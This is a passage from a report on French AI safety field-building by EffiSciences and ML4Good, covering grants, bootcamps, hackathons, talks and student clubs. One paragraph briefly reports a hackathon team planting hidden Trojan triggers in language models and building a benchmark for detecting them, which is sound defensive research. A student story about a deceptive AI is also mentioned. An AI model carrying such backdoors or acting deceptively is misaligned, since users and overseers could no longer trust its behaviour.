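Open Philanthropy paid for much of the expansion. It gave €53,000 for a German camp (*Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*) and £82,300 for two camps in the United Kingdom. In January 2025 it gave £114,504 to ML4Good itself (*ML4Good*, 2025). Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. This is about $955,000, more than twice the known grants to EffiSciences in its first two years.

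By 2025 ML4Good was running 12 camps a year. CeSIA put the number of students at 250 a year, which fits camps of about 20 people. ML4Good lists Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil and Colombia among the countries it had reached. *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* describes what its author believed was the first camp in Asia.

The camps also became less technical. The curriculum in ML4Good's *ML4G 2.0* still draws on MLAB, but has many more workshops on strategy, governance and the concepts of AI safety. In July 2025 ML4Good scheduled its first governance camp, which required no technical knowledge. About 40% of its material came from the technical course, according to Oliveira, and Ségerie was to teach there. ML4Good was also recruiting more people with work experience, partly because they were easier to place in jobs. Its board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner and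 did not want recruits to spend years moving from one fellowship to another.

In 2026 the camps lasted eight days. ML4Good advertised spring sessions in Western Europe, Central Europe, Canada and South Africa, then scheduled four more for September and October, three of them in France.

Evidence of results has not kept up with this growth. ML4Good's spring 2026 announcement lists the UK's AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and CeSIA among the places where former participants have worked, but gives no numbers. Participants agree to complete surveys after the camp, but Oliveira gave no survey results and said there was little other follow-up. Individual accounts are positive. One person applied because of the post *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp*, attended the French camp in 2025, and left with a step-by-step plan for contributing to the field.

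ML4Good could now test its effect much better than EffiSciences could in 2023. A typical camp attracts 130 to 150 applications. The organisers interview about 40 people, mainly about their motivation and plans, and accept 20. The 20 they turn down after an interview are probably almost as motivated as those they accept. ML4Good could get a reasonable, if imperfect, estimate of the camp's effect by comparing what the two groups are doing two years later.

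## Hackathons, talks and weekly student groups

EffiSciences also ran shorter events, which reached far more students than the bootcamps but recruited very few of them. The first large one was a hackathon, where teams work on a technical problem against a deadline. EffiSciences organised it in October 2022 with 42 AI, the AI association of the Paris coding school 42. About 150 students came. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI, gave talks.

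A second, remote hackathon on the same problem ran from 6 January to mid-March 2023. For this one, EffiSciences, then a year old, joined Challenge Data, a well-established yearly series of machine learning contests tied to Stéphane Mallat's course at the Collège de France, a Paris institution that gives public lectures and awards no degrees. The Collège de France launched thirteen new challenges that season, including ones from the hedge fund CFM, the French financial markets regulator and the Paris suburban railway. The contest also counted as an assignment in an AI course, so some students had a reason to enter that was unrelated to AI safety.

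### A classifier that learns the wrong thing

The main example in EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the contest page, is a classifier that researchers trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and many patients in the training images already had one. A drain shows up as a plain line, which is much easier to detect than the collapse, so the classifier learned to look for drains. It did well on the training data, but it would tend to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

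This is a problem of underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training data equally well. More images of the same kind would not help, because these rules would fit them too.

For the contest, EffiSciences built a simple version of the problem from photographs of celebrities. Each picture showed a young or an old face with the word "young" or "old" printed over it, and the task was to classify the face by age. In the 20,000 labelled training images, the word always matched the face. In about 70,000 unlabelled test images, it matched only half the time. Two classifiers that are both perfect in training then give very different results:

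| Face and printed word | In the training set? | Share of the test set | Classifier that reads the word | Classifier that judges the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young face, "young" | Yes | 25% | Right | Right |
| Old face, "old" | Yes | 25% | Right | Right |
| Young face, "old" | No | 25% | Wrong | Right |
| Old face, "young" | No | 25% | Wrong | Right |

The classifier that reads the word scores 50% on the test set, no better than chance. An ordinary network will probably score close to this, since networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, and printed letters are simpler than signs of age.

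Participants could not label images by hand or bring in other datasets. They could start from a pretrained network only if it had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A reader of the announcement asked whether picking out the parts of such a network that respond to faces would count as hand-labelling. The question was relevant because any hint from a person that faces matter and letters do not would resolve the ambiguity.

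### Training two heads to disagree

EffiSciences offered a baseline called DivDis, a method that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) had developed for this kind of problem in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their example is a classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may have learned to recognise the animals or just the backgrounds, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which.

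DivDis works in two stages. In the first, a single network processes each image and passes the result to two or more "heads", small output layers that each give their own answer. Every head must classify the labelled images correctly. The heads must also give answers on the unlabelled images that are statistically independent of one another, so that knowing one head's answer is no help in guessing another's. The training procedure measures any dependence as mutual information:

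I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) × log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a,b) is the share of images on which head A outputs a and head B outputs b, and the sum runs over all four combinations of "young" and "old". Suppose both heads classify by the printed word, so they output "old, old" on half of the test images and "young, young" on the other half. Each of these two combinations has a share of 1/2, where independence would give 1/4, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If one head classifies by the word and the other by the face, all four combinations are equally common and the mutual information is 0. Training pushes the heads toward this second case.

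DivDis penalises mutual information between the heads because simply rewarding disagreement would let both rely on the printed word. One head could predict the class the word names and the other the opposite class. They would disagree on every image, but their mutual information would still be 1 bit. A further term in the training objective discourages a head from predicting the same class for the whole unlabelled set.

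The second stage is to choose a head. Lee and colleagues sort the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree, obtain the correct labels for the few at the top, and keep the head that gets the most right. They usually used 16 labels, though in some experiments one was enough. In the contest, a team could use the leaderboard instead of these labels, by submitting each head's answers separately and keeping the head with the higher score. EffiSciences allowed repeated submissions for this reason. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing without new labels, by using Grad-CAM, the heat-map method from the Turing Seminar, to show a person whether a head relies on the right part of the image.

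DivDis reached 97% accuracy on an easier practice set, where the task was to classify hair colour. It reached only 64% on age after training on a subset of the images. Age was probably much harder for the second head to learn because it depends on many subtle cues, whereas hair colour is nearly as easy to pick up as a printed word.

The 64% figure is ambiguous. The chosen head may have predicted age poorly, with about 64% accuracy on every kind of image. Or it may have been right on all the matching images and only 28% of the conflicting ones, which would mean it was still relying mostly on the word. Either way, the problem was far from solved, which made it a good subject for a contest.

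### What the hackathons achieved

Dana and colleagues counted three people, out of about 150 students, who became highly involved in AI safety because of the two hackathons. They give 150 both as the attendance in October and as the total for the two events, so it is unclear how many people the remote contest added. The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 per highly involved person, which is about twice the bootcamp's figure. Neither figure seems to include much of the organisers' time.

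The organisers thought they had spent too much time and money for these results. They wrote that if they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where students would think hard about the risks of AI instead of spending their hours on PyTorch. But they believed the hackathons had made EffiSciences known to many people and institutions in France.

The way EffiSciences presented the contest may partly explain the result. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, EffiSciences described it as a sub-problem of alignment and said a benchmark from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, had inspired it. But the contest page presented an ordinary robustness problem, with examples from hospitals and from models trained on data from rich countries and used elsewhere. This was a sensible way to get a safety problem into a respected series, but it meant that a team could do well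 without considering whether advanced AI might be dangerous. According to the Collège de France's *Presentations of the 2023 challenge winners*, the winner also took first place in four of the other twelve challenges, one of them jointly, so the contest evidently appealed to people who enjoy machine learning competitions, whatever the subject.

Technical events can attract people who would not come to hear about catastrophe. *A Weekend on Neural Network Interpretability* (2023) describes a two-day EffiSciences course in Paris that May. Its author attended mainly to learn some technical details, and it was their first formal introduction to AI safety. Participants completed a notebook on Grad-CAM on the first morning and applied the logit lens to GPT-2 on the second. On both afternoons the author was too tired to follow much, and they thought the last day covered too many papers. The group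 also discussed the worry that interpretability is no panacea and serves partly as a "cool" subject for introducing machine learning practitioners to safety. The author valued talking to people who had thought about these issues for much longer. This is only one person's account, and their experience may not have been typical.

### Four weekends with Apart Research

EffiSciences had a better experience as a local host for Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that ran weekend hackathons online and at several sites at once. EffiSciences provided the Paris site for four of them. It only had to book a university room, since Apart paid for the food, supplied the topic and speakers, and awarded the prizes.

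The first, EffiSciences' *AI Interpretability Hackathon ENS Ulm*, took place in November 2022. Teams of one to six people could work in a room open from nine in the morning until midnight. Neel Nanda gave an online introduction on the Friday evening, and teams had to submit a short report by one o'clock on Sunday. Unlike at the Collège de France, where accuracy was the only criterion, judges gave equal weight to novelty, generality, reproducibility and value to interpretability, and double weight to relevance to safety. Teams therefore had to argue that their results mattered for the long-term safety of AI, which is close to what the organisers later wanted from a thinkathon.

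Across all sites, about 70 people submitted 25 projects. Apart's *Results from the interpretability hackathon* includes a survey of 28 participants, whose average estimate of their own chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5% to 60%. The starting figure is more informative than the rise because it shows that respondents, who were probably among the keenest participants, already thought on average that they were more likely than not to enter the field. Dana and colleagues likewise found that the format suited students who already knew about AI risks and had some technical training.

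The next event, in December, was about testing AI systems and drew 34 participants and 11 projects worldwide. Ségerie, Clément Dumas and Liam Imadache planted hidden triggers, known as Trojans, in language models and built a small benchmark for methods of detecting them. They kept some triggers secret and offered €50 to the first person to propose a way to find them. The judges agreed with the team that attacks of this kind were well ahead of defences. Alignment Jam (2023), the series these weekends belonged to, returned to mechanistic interpretability in January, and ML Safety Report's *Robustness & Evolution* lists Paris among the sites. A weekend on AI governance followed in the spring.

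EffiSciences' teams won three prizes. Dana and colleagues report a second place in governance and a first and a fourth in interpretability. They may have confused two of the events, since the entry by Ségerie's team is fourth on Apart's list of winners for December. By June 2023, none of the projects had become a finished publication. This is no great failure, since two days is very little time for research, but the weekends had given students practice and had not yet contributed to the field.

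EffiSciences used the format again in November 2023, at the end of the next Turing Seminar. *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon* reports 28 projects by 44 participants. The organisers supplied a list of topics, and they thought the work was better than the year before, when students had chosen their own. Many of the projects were essays or literature reviews, on subjects such as open-sourcing powerful models, the EU's AI Act and the safety plans of large AI companies. One was a short story about a deceptive AI. The most technical of the published projects used a method called dictionary learning to break a vision model's activity down into simpler features. Its author judged 46 of 100 random features to have a single clear meaning, compared with 2 of 100 random neurons. The event was much closer to a thinkathon than to the October 2022 hackathon, and these students had already had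 two months of teaching.

### Talks

Talks reached the most students, but of the about 250 who attended one, roughly 10 were still in contact with EffiSciences in June 2023, and being in contact required much less than being highly involved. The speakers adapted Shah's introductory talks for people who knew little machine learning and described some existing research as examples of work in the field. There was also a question-and-answer session with Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

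Dana and colleagues blamed the lack of quick feedback between speaker and audience, and concluded that persuading people seems to require one-to-one contact. They still thought talks were a useful way to become known at a school before proposing something larger.

The speakers at separate talks for researchers were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who works on mathematical guarantees for the safety of AI systems. Dana and colleagues report that these talks brought in senior academics and led to collaborations, which they do not name. The organisation wanted AI safety to gain academic acceptance, so interesting a few professors could help it more than filling a lecture hall with students.

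### Study groups and Friday meetings

In November 2022, EffiSciences started the Lovelace programme, four groups of five students who were to meet weekly and work on AI safety projects. Most of the students had already been to an ML4Good camp. The organisers had little time for mentoring and hoped that the members of each group would hold one another to their plans.

The groups that met remotely had trouble finding times to meet and soon stopped. Some students lost motivation once they were on their own, or were too busy. They could ask the organisers for help, but didn't. For future attempts, Dana and colleagues recommended a minimum amount of assigned work each week, weekly meetings, and a session with a mentor at least every three weeks.

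These were some of EffiSciences' most motivated students, and many had recently spent ten days on the subject. If they drifted away within months, a bootcamp's effect can fade quickly when nothing organised follows it. EffiSciences counted the people the camps had made highly involved soon after the camps ended, so its count may overstate the lasting effect.

The Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, which the organisers called Frid'AIs, did much better. Each one had a talk, a discussion, and then time to work side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people in the spring of 2023 to about 15 every week two months later. Students met in person at a fixed time and place, and someone else had prepared the content. A student who missed one meeting could come to the next, whereas a Lovelace group lost a fifth of its members when one was absent. But the Friday meetings also required much less effort.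 Having 15 students at a talk is a sign of a healthy community, but it does not show that they were getting further with research than the Lovelace students had.

### The effective altruism club at ENS Ulm

ENS Ulm also had an effective altruism club, Altruisme Efficace ENS Ulm, which was separate from EffiSciences and covered the movement's whole range of causes. It advertises introductory meetings and projects that combine effective altruism with academic research. In 2022–2023 the club had ten members, and four or five came to a typical session. Its organiser that year worked on it part-time and found that the standard advice for such groups, which came mostly from large English-speaking universities, often didn't work in Paris.

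The school's small size was one obstacle. The organiser estimated that little more than 2,000 students were on site, and a meeting needed about eight people to feel like a group. The club began recruiting across PSL, the larger university that includes ENS Ulm. After nobody came to one session, the organiser wrote individually to all 300 people on the mailing list. Eight came to the next session, although some recipients found the personal emails a little creepy. When very few people came, they moved from the classroom to sofas and made tea, which was less awkward than lecturing to one person.

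New effective altruism groups usually run a fellowship, in which members read several articles a week and then discuss them. At ENS Ulm, the students would not read even one. The organiser replaced the readings with dense presentations that included exercises and debates, and ran each session twice a week so that busy students could choose a time. Attendance became steadier once there was nothing to prepare. An experienced organiser from abroad doubted that these students were busier than those at MIT, since people at many universities say their students are too busy and then go on to build successful clubs. The club's organiser admitted to having no timetables to compare. The Friday meetings also required no preparation.

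Suspicion of the ideas themselves was harder to deal with. Utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, has a bad reputation in France. Some people there also have a low opinion of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing did much to inspire effective altruism. French critics sometimes accuse him of prejudice against disabled people. The organiser stopped using phrases like "doing good better" and spoke instead of improving the world through reason, evidence and philosophy. The club also never talked about donations, which are central to effective altruism elsewhere. Some students still saw its members as "weird people giving money to the poor in Africa".

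In the second semester, members spent the sessions on short projects, with one week to choose a topic, one to do the work and one to present it. The organiser thought individual conversations about careers had been the most valuable activity of the year, which fits what Dana and colleagues had concluded from their talks. In May the club contacted the school's administration to make itself better known. As a result, the school agreed to pay the organiser to teach a seminar and to advise students on high-impact careers, a role the careers office had been looking to fill.

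### Other French schools

There is little record of similar groups elsewhere in France. Altruisme Efficace Ensae is an effective altruism group at ENSAE, a graduate school of statistics and economics in Palaiseau, south of Paris, but its public page lists no past events. At École polytechnique, the country's best-known engineering school, Ségerie supervised students who worked on AI safety for their compulsory group science project. This was coursework under a visiting supervisor, so it isn't evidence of a student group. Informal groups may well have existed at these and other schools without leaving a public record.
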